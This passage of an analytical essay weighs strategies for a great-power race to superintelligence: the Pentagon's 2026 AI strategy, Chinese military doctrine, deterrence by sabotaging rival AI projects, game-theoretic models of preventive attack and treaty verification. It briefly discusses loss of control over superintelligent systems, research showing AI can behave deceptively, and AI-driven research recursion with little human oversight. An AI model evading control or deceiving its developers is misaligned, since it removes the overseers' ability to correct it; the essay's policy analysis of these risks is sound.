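The American government has since made military AI dominance an official goal, though it uses the term in a more ordinary sense. On January 9, 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The Department of War's strategy (2026) does not define dominance. It describes building on an existing lead over adversaries in "integrating this technology" and sets the goal of an "AI-first" force that redesigns its work around AI. In its announcement,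 the department promised to make the United States the "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force", according to Bernama's *Pentagon Announces Launch Of AI Development Strategy For Defence Sector* (2026).

The strategy orders seven projects, each under a single leader who reports progress every month.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
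| Agent Network | AI agents help commanders, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | AI improves the simulation of combat |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence about an enemy's technology leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence changes from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Three million soldiers and civilian staff get access to leading AI models |
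| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take over office work |

Some of the seven projects are described vaguely. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, found Project Grant the most mysterious. It suggested that Open Arsenal might mean quickly updating the software in existing weapons when an enemy introduces something new. That would be useful, but much less ambitious than inventing a weapon within hours.

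Most of the strategy is about speed. The military is to have new AI models within 30 days of their public release. A board will meet monthly to waive internal rules that get in the way, and exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding. The strategy says the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define "alignment", which in AI research means getting a system to pursue the aims its designers intended. If Hegseth meant it in that sense, he reverses the reasoning of Aschenbrenner, who wanted a lead so that the United States could slow down and solve that problem without being overtaken.

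The strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future", whereas Aschenbrenner's race ends when somebody wins. The strategy also gives no figures to show that the United States is ahead. Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, has said the department historically made too little use of AI.

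The Pentagon's language became more ambitious in November 2026. On November 13, it renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said its mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain". Taken literally, that is the goal Aschenbrenner had in mind.

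The office's work has hardly changed. It still supports the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, and its existing programs and contracts continue under the new name, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The office uses "super intelligence" to mean any AI, as the September executive order does. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term "more aspirational than accurate". Even so, a cautious foreign general may well plan for the mission statement rather than the list of programs.

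### What China says it wants

China's People's Liberation Army expects warfare to become "intelligentized". In its account, armies first mechanized, with tanks and aircraft, then "informatized", by connecting their forces through networks, and will next build AI into weapons, planning and command. China's 2019 defense white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. In 2022, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster.

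Elsa Kania, an American scholar who studied Chinese military writing for *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), found strategists who hoped AI would let China leap ahead of the United States instead of slowly catching up. Some expected combat to become too fast for human commanders to follow. The Chinese army's purchases have been less dramatic. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined 343 of its AI contracts from 2020 in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) and found that much of the money went to autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, and maintenance and supply. They estimated that the army spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military.

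Beijing officially denies that it wants supremacy. The 2019 white paper says China will never seek hegemony, and in 2021 China submitted a position paper to a United Nations arms conference urging major powers not to pursue absolute military advantage through AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, which is a fair description of Amodei's coalition as seen from outside. China gives up little by making such promises, especially while it is behind, and the same white paper does not rule out force against Taiwan. Still, the doctrine and the contracts together show an army that wants to use AI widely and well, much as Hegseth's does, but they don't show a national race to superintelligence.

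### The premises it cannot do without

The case for a race could hold even if some of its dates are wrong. If superintelligence arrived in 2035 instead of 2027, the United States would have more time to prepare but the same reasons for wanting to be first.

Aschenbrenner's case for reaching military superiority first depends on the claim that the first state to have superintelligence can dominate the rest. He says himself that the democracies could fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere. If superintelligence were like that, coming second would be unpleasant but bearable, and a reckless race would be hard to justify. The Pentagon's strategy doesn't depend on this claim, because an army can benefit from good AI even if nobody ever gains a decisive strategic advantage. Adopting the strategy therefore doesn't mean that the government has accepted Aschenbrenner's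 argument.

The argument also assumes that the winner can control what it builds, and Amadori and colleagues consider this assumption central. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that research showing AI systems can behave deceptively has made it harder to take for granted. The plan to buy time relies on a somewhat weaker assumption, that control is achievable with another year or two of work. But the government would have to use its lead for that work, and the January strategy gives officials a strong incentive not to.

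Finally, the argument requires that an authoritarian rival be close enough to win and that an American race make the rival's victory less likely. Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, so even he was describing a race that China had not fully joined. He could reply that by the time there was clear evidence that China had joined, it would be too late. That is a serious point, but a Chinese official could make the same argument about an American office whose stated mission is decisive military superiority.

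## The case for deterring any bid for dominance by threat of sabotage

A Chinese official who believed that the United States was close to decisive military superiority could try to sabotage the American project before it succeeded, instead of racing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect any great power in that position to consider sabotage, and they propose to turn that expectation into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

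The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but a state would act before its rival's AI was finished, rather than retaliate after an attack, and would mainly target the AI project itself.

### From spying to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state watching a rival pull ahead in AI has a strong reason to interfere. If the rival loses control of a superintelligence, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, the weaker state is at the rival's mercy.

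They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely, much as Aschenbrenner expects. A country that managed this might reach superintelligence before anyone could respond. It would also run the greatest risk of losing control, because people would barely supervise the work. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore expect even a country's allies to be alarmed if it tried.

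A state could start by spying on the project to learn what it was doing and where it was weak. It would then move to covert sabotage. Hackers might spoil a training run so that the finished model performed badly, or a blackmailed employee might tamper with the training data. The best-known sabotage of this kind is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. If covert methods failed, the state could openly hack a data center's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it. After that it could bomb the data center, although Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. The most severe step would be to threaten things unrelated to AI, which would turn the dispute into an ordinary confrontation between great powers.

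This could easily go wrong, so the plan includes measures to make it more predictable. States would tell each other which projects they find intolerable and how they would respond at each step. They would build data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. They would prepare cyberattacks effective enough that they wouldn't need missiles, and learn to tell a dangerous project from a data center that only runs chatbots. They would also avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals could no longer stop them, even though governments normally protect what they value most.

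Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, found it unclear whether the original paper was making a forecast or a recommendation. A defender of the paper replied in the comments on their article that it is both. States can already spy on and cripple each other's AI projects, and they have a motive to do so. The recommendation is that they preserve this mutual vulnerability as the technology changes. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect it to last forever, but they hope it would hold for some years, until states could move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

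MAIM can work only if rivals can detect a dangerous project and stop it, and if the state running it believes they would.

### Preventive attack and the commitment problem

A preventive attack is one a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND distinguishes it from a preemptive attack, which a state makes because it thinks the enemy is about to strike. Preventive attacks are usually illegal, though preemptive ones may be legal. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage under MAIM as preemption and self-defense because they consider a bid for total dominance itself aggressive. Most such sabotage would be preventive by Mueller's definition, because a country training a powerful model may be years from attacking anyone.

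In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that war is costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on roughly what it would decide. He argued that rational leaders might still fail to agree because each side has secrets and an incentive to bluff. Another reason is the commitment problem, in which one side will later be strong enough to break an agreement and cannot convincingly promise not to.

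Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even if neither side is bluffing or misinformed. If the shift is large and fast enough, any compensation the rising state can offer beforehand is worth less than what the declining state expects to lose.

A toy case with invented numbers shows how the choice looks to the declining state. It expects 50 units of security if it stops its rival's AI project and 10 if it does not. Attacking costs 15 units whether or not it works. Let *p* be the chance that the sabotage succeeds. Attacking is better than doing nothing if

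50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) − 15 > 10

which simplifies to 40*p* > 15. Attack pays only if sabotage succeeds more than 37.5 percent of the time.

Suppose the chance of success is 60 percent. The attack is then worth 19 units on average. If the rival offered a deal that left the declining state with 30, the state would be better off accepting, provided it believed the offer. But once the rival had its decisive lead, it could cut the 30 to 10 and nobody could stop it. The declining state can foresee this, so it values the offer at 10 and attacks.

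The cost of an attack matters as much as its chance of success. If a cyberattack costs only 2 units, it is worthwhile at any chance of success above 5 percent. Mueller argues that nearly everything in conventional warfare is expensive, but some ways of attacking an AI company are so cheap that a state might try them with little hope of success.

The leading state can also have a motive to attack. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages as well as to deny them to others. A country that had just reached AGI might sabotage the runner-up to remain the only country with it.

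All this depends on how large a shift in power leaders expect. Fearon himself, writing in the same RAND volume as Mueller, doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power overcome another. If leaders on both sides agreed with him, the 10 in the toy case would be much closer to 50, and there would be little reason to attack. But leaders who mistakenly believed a shift was coming could still attack.

### Why the nuclear comparison is imperfect

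Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence work. Everyone knows what would trigger retaliation. The victim can see the attack coming and knows who launched it. Its own weapons would survive, and enough of them would get through. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They think AI deterrence clearly lacks an agreed trigger, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding, and they are doubtful about the other three.

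Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard, because a state that plans to stop a project before it becomes dangerous doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike. This meets the objection about retaliation. They also argue that attribution is unnecessary, since the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody would know who did it. That is true when sabotage is used to stop a project, but they also want to use it to warn a state that it has crossed a line. The ladder therefore needs attribution, because a government that doesn't know who damaged its data center doesn't know whose line it crossed or whom to negotiate with.

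Nuclear deterrence has another advantage, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses in a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the up-front cost. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, retaliation would cause a loss of 1,000 units and the up-front losses are negligible, the prize must be worth more than about 111 units to justify striking. If retaliation would cause a loss of 2,000 units, the prize must be worth more than about 222. Each side therefore has more reason to wait when a nuclear war would be more destructive.

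In the paper's model of a race to AGI, the amount of possible damage doesn't affect a state's decision to race. A state that holds back is no safer, because its rival may release a dangerous system anyway. If that is right, fear of a disaster won't slow the race by itself. MAIM can be seen as an attempt to add a penalty for going ahead, in the form of threatened sabotage.

Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. The Cold War peace held, he says, because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes first strikes a standing policy.

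### Seeing a dangerous project

A state cannot sabotage a project it doesn't know about, and it may sabotage a harmless one by mistake. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold considers this the plan's critical weakness. The American government might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud service. American sabotage could then start a conflict over a harmless project. Or American spies might watch China's data centers closely and still miss a new design that made the centers far more productive.

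Something like the second mistake has already happened. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, with much less computing infrastructure than American companies used for comparable models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold concludes that counting chips and data centers is a poor way to judge progress, and that spies would also have to follow new algorithms and model designs, and more efficient ways of learning from data.

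He has three other worries. Progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to understand. Many labs, some with several sites, are working on advanced AI at once. And a spy who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal what is needed to get there, so the rival may not tolerate being spied on, even for the sake of stability.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that analysts can't count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

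Suppose the state in the toy case thinks there is only an even chance that the project would lead to dominance, and that it would keep its 50 units if the project turned out to be harmless. That halves the expected gain from successful sabotage, so an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 75 percent. If the state thinks the chance of dominance is below 37.5 percent, even an attack certain to succeed isn't worthwhile. Doubt should therefore make a calm government more patient, but a frightened one may treat every ambiguous sign as the worst case, because missing a real threat would be much worse than reacting to a false one.

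Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Rivals would spy on each other, misread the evidence and think about attacking even if nobody had ever proposed MAIM. They are right about that, so the objection doesn't show that the world would be safer without deterrence. But a policy of sabotage can make the consequences of those mistakes worse. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Mueller, Mazarr and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman warned that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and, in a passage Mazarr quotes, feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

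Critics also say that MAIM has no clear red line. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem, since each advance is too small to justify an attack but together they may lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at intelligence recursion, when a huge fleet of AI systems builds the next generation with no human help. They say rivals would clearly be justified in stopping this. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that if it proved too fast, states could agree on an earlier line.

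This answers the claim that MAIM has no red line, but the line would be hard to detect. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of self-reinforcing AI progress. If people's share of the research shrinks a little every month, a foreign intelligence agency would struggle to tell when it has reached zero, and the company itself might not be sure.

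Hendrycks and Khoja add that threats don't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. This is a fair point, although both sides would at least recognize an attack on a power grid when it happened.

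### Stopping it

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. The victim can rebuild a data center or move a training run elsewhere. AI developers are also learning to spread training over many sites, and a determined military project could go underground. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

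Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI development is vulnerable today. It takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers that are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. Security at most labs is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but only with time and money it would otherwise spend on staying ahead.

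They have the stronger argument if the aim is delay, because a state doesn't need to destroy the whole industry to stop a recursion at a critical moment. But delay is worth less than success. If sabotage in the toy case only delayed the rival, and so raised the state's security from 10 to 30 instead of 50, it would have to work more than 75 percent of the time to be worth 15 units. The state would also have to keep attacking a rival that learned from each attempt.

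The sabotage methods with the best chance of success are also the most provocative. According to Mueller, an attack subtle enough to hide may not achieve much, and nobody could bomb American data centers anonymously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, foresee AI projects becoming highly resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, which they call dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja ask states not to harden their projects that far, but companies have good reasons to keep out hackers whatever their governments want, since a lab open to Chinese sabotage is probably open to criminals too.

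The commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests stealing the model as a gentler form of sabotage. A theft narrows the gap between the two countries without breaking anything. But it would not reduce the danger of losing control, and it would put a possibly uncontrollable system in two countries instead of one.

### Making the threat believable

A state that could stop its rival might still not try, for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In the toy case, if the expected loss from attacking rises from 15 units to 40, attacking is not worthwhile even if it is certain to succeed.

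Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat as evidence that vague deterrence works. This is awkward for their argument, because if the threat protects the power grid from China, it may protect the data centers as well. Their comparison of MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program has a similar weakness, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Custom is another obstacle, because governments regard training an AI model as a normal business activity and bombing a data center as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their prediction may be right, but nuclear deterrence came to seem normal only after the use of two atomic bombs and years of crises.

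A state that has fallen behind may still be willing to take the risk. Mueller recalls Japan in 1941, which attacked the United States because its leaders thought the alternative was even worse. He and his RAND colleagues also doubt that the leading state could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate in kind. A losing state might gladly sacrifice its own AI program to destroy a better one.

A threat of sabotage is most believable when the state making it is desperate, and neither the United States nor China seems desperate now. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts don't expect to face a profound strategic disadvantage soon and care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model. China might want the United States to reach AGI first. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy, in which China would let the Americans do the expensive research, steal the results and apply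 them better. If China took that approach, sabotaging American research would be counterproductive.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a deeper objection to deterrence by sabotage. A state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged. If the result is about the same either way, the state may as well take the chance and continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The racer would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. It might switch to less risky methods if its rivals tied their threats to recursion. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know how determined it was. These are real benefits, but most of them come from obstructing the racer, which doesn't answer the objection that the threat wouldn't deter it.

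A better reply is that MAIM requires a state to give up only its bid for dominance. A state that complied could keep its data centers and go on using AI in its economy and its army, while one that ignored the threat could lose those as well and might end up in a war. The two outcomes are the same only if the sabotage is very precise. More destructive sabotage would therefore deter better, but it would also be more likely to bring retaliation.

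### Vulnerability or resilience

Some of the critics at RAND have since proposed the opposite policy. Frelinger and Mueller call theirs "AGI Rideout". Borrowing from measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, it would make the American AI industry resilient enough that rivals would gain little by attacking it and American progress could continue.

Under Mazarr's version, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch Chinese progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would disperse, hide and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that get out of control. He thinks these dangers are more likely than a sudden bid for world domination, because superintelligence will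 probably arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields.

Resilience and MAIM are hard to combine. Mueller observes that a country cannot both protect its AI industry from attack as fully as possible and leave it exposed to reassure rivals. If Mazarr is right about the pace of AI progress, resilience is clearly better, because a rival would never face a single moment when it had to attack or submit. But if a recursion could produce superintelligence within months, China might see a well-protected American project as one it could no longer stop, and attack before the protection was finished. Mazarr accepts that a single, obvious threshold on the way to superintelligence could change his assessment.

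His promise not to attack also has a commitment problem. China could easily keep it while the race was close, but not if its leaders came to believe they were about to lose for good. MAIM does better because each country can punish the other for breaking an agreement as long as both countries' projects remain open to sabotage, so an agreement doesn't have to rest on trust alone. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence would lead to negotiated limits and inspections.

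But the American government might not be able to keep its side of such an arrangement. Mueller notes that the country's AI industry is very large, has many facilities that could replace one another, and belongs mostly to several private companies. Washington would have to persuade all of these companies to stay easy to sabotage.

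## The case for agreed limits on the race

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats of sabotage will eventually lead to negotiated limits. Katzke and Futerman want governments to negotiate the limits directly. They propose a treaty in which states promise not to build superintelligence and let one another check that they are keeping the promise. It would cover only projects at the frontier of general-purpose AI, because they think a treaty on all AI could not work. Military drones and similar systems would need separate agreements.

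Katzke and Futerman start by accepting race advocates' premises that the first superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. They then argue that if these premises are true, a race is far more dangerous than its advocates admit.

### How the premises turn against the race

If superintelligence would give the United States a decisive advantage, its rivals would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race without that risk. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. It might hide the project, but data centers, power use and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. Or China might think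 its chances of winning were good enough without an attack, but then the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety.

A fourth possibility is that China would see the danger but not attack, for fear of retaliation. Katzke and Futerman reply that China might gamble on a limited attack, perhaps by hacking, and expect the United States not to respond with nuclear weapons. They cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which players who had fallen behind regularly went to war, though players have much less to lose than real leaders.

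Spying makes the problem worse. If China can steal the American model, as Soviet spies stole secrets of the Manhattan Project, it will keep up with little effort. If it can't, it has more reason to use force. Very strict security might also put off talented researchers and would probably concentrate the work in a few places that an enemy could bomb.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the premises of the race increase the danger of losing control of a superintelligence, however large that danger is. They don't estimate its likelihood. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. It would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, which would leave little time to find out whether methods that controlled one version would control the next. Even an obedient superintelligence would give its few controllers enormous power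 over their fellow citizens, which could undermine the democracy the race is meant to protect.

These arguments apply to Aschenbrenner, who expects a decisive lead, but not to someone who wants better AI for the army without expecting one. He thinks a large lead would give the United States time to be careful, but the larger the lead, the more reason its rivals would have to attack.

### The trust dilemma

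An advocate of racing could accept all of this and reply that China will race anyway. In that case, if the United States held back, it would still face most of the same dangers and would also lose the race.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on which game the two states are playing. The table shows one state's payoff, in invented units, for each combination of choices. The other state faces the same payoffs.

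| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 4 | 1 |
| **This state races** | 3 | 2 |

The race is a trust dilemma, a situation in which each side prefers joint restraint but races if it expects the other to race. Once both sides are holding back or both are racing, neither gains by switching alone, so either outcome can last.

Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. Restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better if

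1 + 3*p* > 2 + *p*

which means that *p* must be above 50 percent.

Swapping the 4 and the 3 makes racing alone worth more than joint restraint. Restraint is then worth 1 + 2*p* and racing 2 + 2*p*. Racing is better by one unit whatever the other side does, so both states race and get 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if it describes the race to superintelligence, trust won't help, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

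The dispute is therefore about whether a state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman think it would, because a lone racer could still provoke an attack, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. But a lone racer would be under less pressure to cut corners, since no rival would be close behind. Much of the evidence about the dangers of a race shows only that the outcome is bad when both states race, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma.

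The ranking depends heavily on how dangerous people think superintelligence is. Suppose safely dominating the world is worth 6 units to a state and any of the disasters leaves it with nothing. If the chance of disaster is *x*, racing alone is worth 6(1 − *x*), compared with 4 for joint restraint. An official who puts *x* at 50 percent values racing at 3, as in the table, and wants a treaty. One who puts it at 10 percent values racing at 5.4 and wants to race. The two options are worth the same when *x* is one third.

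Whether a state should hold back also depends on how bad it would be to do so alone. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. They conclude that states could cooperate even if they couldn't check on each other very well. But the premise of a decisive advantage also makes holding back alone terrible, because the state that did so would be at its rival's mercy. If that outcome were worth −7 instead of 0, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back.

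In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma by revising its payoffs. They start with the game that advocates of a race seem to have in mind, in which racing alone is worth 4 to a country, joint restraint 3, a joint race 2 and lone restraint 0. They lower the value of a joint race to 1 because of its dangers, and that of racing alone to 3 because the first country with AGI might not get a decisive advantage. They raise the value of joint restraint to 5 because cooperation would reduce the danger of war and help states solve safety problems.

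They warn that only the order of these numbers matters, but their conclusion still depends on the last change. Without it, restraint is as good as racing if the other side is certain to hold back, and worse in every other case. Their conclusion therefore requires cooperation to be valuable in itself, which is harder to show than the danger of a race.

Restraint can make sense for both governments even if each puts its own interests before humanity's. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build a superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If these leaders think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control of their own, they will build one. If an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to 5 percent, the same leaders would hold back.

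### What the extra time would be for

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that safety research needs a developer who is able to stop. They use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI development is safe as long as the latest system's abilities stay within the range its developers can handle. Testing can show that a system has gone beyond that range, but the result is useless if competition prevents the developer from stopping. If a race doubles the pace of progress, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

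Advocates of speed reply that safety researchers need more capable models, both to study and to use as assistants. If so, slowing AI down also slows safety research. But many of the dangers aren't purely technical. Even with better safety research and more capable models, China would still fear an American superintelligence, and legislatures couldn't deliberate ten times faster.

*Against racing to AGI* also denies that countries were racing when it appeared in 2025. Governments were investing little in the most advanced models, researchers moved freely between countries, and many companies published their models for anyone to use. That claim is harder to defend since the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 described military AI as a race, although the strategy doesn't aim at superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's more lasting point is that a country that starts racing because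 it expects others to may cause them to race. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, but they note that human extinction may be much worse than foreign domination.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, because nobody knows how to control it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they propose that states first build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use it for a worldwide halt that might last decades. They compare this plan with three alternatives: a US national project to win the race, light regulation of private companies, and mutual threats of sabotage. They judge the risk of losing control to be low only under a halt, and the risk of war to be high under a national project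 or threats of sabotage.

These ratings are the two researchers' own judgments, and they admit that a halt would be hard to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy. Their case for the Off Switch is stronger than their case for the halt, because even a government that doesn't expect extinction might want the option of stopping. However, its rivals might not trust it with that option.

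### What inspectors could check

Arms control usually relies on things that inspectors can count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty prohibited the Soviet Union's SS-20 missile but not its SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Because their warheads were arranged differently, inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

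Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, see no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers are studying what happens inside a model, but their methods don't yet give evidence that experts on both sides would accept as conclusive. An AI treaty would therefore have to rely mainly on the hardware.

The most advanced AI chips come from a small number of factories, so inspectors could in principle count the chips as they leave and check that they arrive at declared data centers. Smuggled chips and chips sold before a treaty would be harder to find. Large data centers are easier to find because their construction is visible from satellites. Katzke and Futerman point out that satellite monitoring also reveals nothing a rival couldn't already see.

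Training runs are harder to monitor, because a data center looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Katzke and Futerman suggest combining several imperfect methods, including outside auditors, whistleblower protections, and built-in mechanisms that could report or limit how owners use their chips.

Inspectors would find a finished model much harder to monitor. A model's weights are a file, and a state that promised to delete them could keep a copy on a few hard drives. Military use is also nearly impossible to police from outside, since the same model can write supply reports and choose targets, and few armies would let foreign inspectors read the instructions they give it. A treaty on superintelligence would therefore have to stop a project before its model finished training.

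Inspections open enough to prove that a state is complying may also reveal secrets that help an enemy attack it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main reason states sign so few arms control treaties. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added that the problem is smallest when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and when the technology is not integrated throughout a country's army and economy.

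Ordinary AI fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need exceptionally large data centers and nobody would yet depend on its product. States could keep its training sites away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors wouldn't see those computers. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic openly aim to build superintelligence and sell their models along the way. Inspectors may be unable to tell whether a company is training its next commercial model or a superintelligence until the model is finished. Katzke and Futerman also admit that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far fewer chips.

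How good inspections must be depends on how sure a state needs to be that its rival is keeping the agreement. Suppose the state initially thinks this is 40 percent likely, and inspectors who would catch 80 percent of cheats find nothing. Out of 100 such rivals, 40 would be honest and 12 of the 60 cheats would escape detection, so the chance that this rival is honest rises to 40 out of 52, or about 77 percent. That is enough if the state needs to be only 50 percent sure, as in the first table, but not if it needs to be 90 percent sure. For 90 percent, the inspectors would have to catch about 93 percent of cheats.

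### Why treaties hold or fail

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that good inspections can confirm that rivals are destroying weapons but can't force them to comply. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it and watched each other do so. But the United States accused Russia of deploying a new missile that broke the treaty, couldn't make Russia reverse the deployment, and withdrew in 2019.

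The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program after signing it. Biology is close to the worst case in Vaynman and Volpe's theory, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. AI is probably easier to monitor than biological weapons as long as it needs huge data centers, but harder to monitor than missiles.

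Fujimoto and Benz mention three further differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead AI development and may not share their government's interest in restraint. AI is digital, so small teams can make progress without much infrastructure. It also changes so quickly that a treaty could be out of date before diplomats finished it. They conclude that it may be too early for AI arms control, and that states could start with confidence-building measures, which make military programs more transparent without limiting them.

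Katzke and Futerman worry less about enforcement than most supporters of a treaty do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman answer that leaders who understood how dangerous a race was would have no reason to cheat, and that the prospect of a conflict would be enough to restrain them. This follows from their model, but it requires leaders in every capable state to agree about the danger, and to keep agreeing after elections and coups. *Against racing to AGI* is more cautious, concluding that enforcement would have to be very strong, though it finds few concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions.

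### What governments have agreed to

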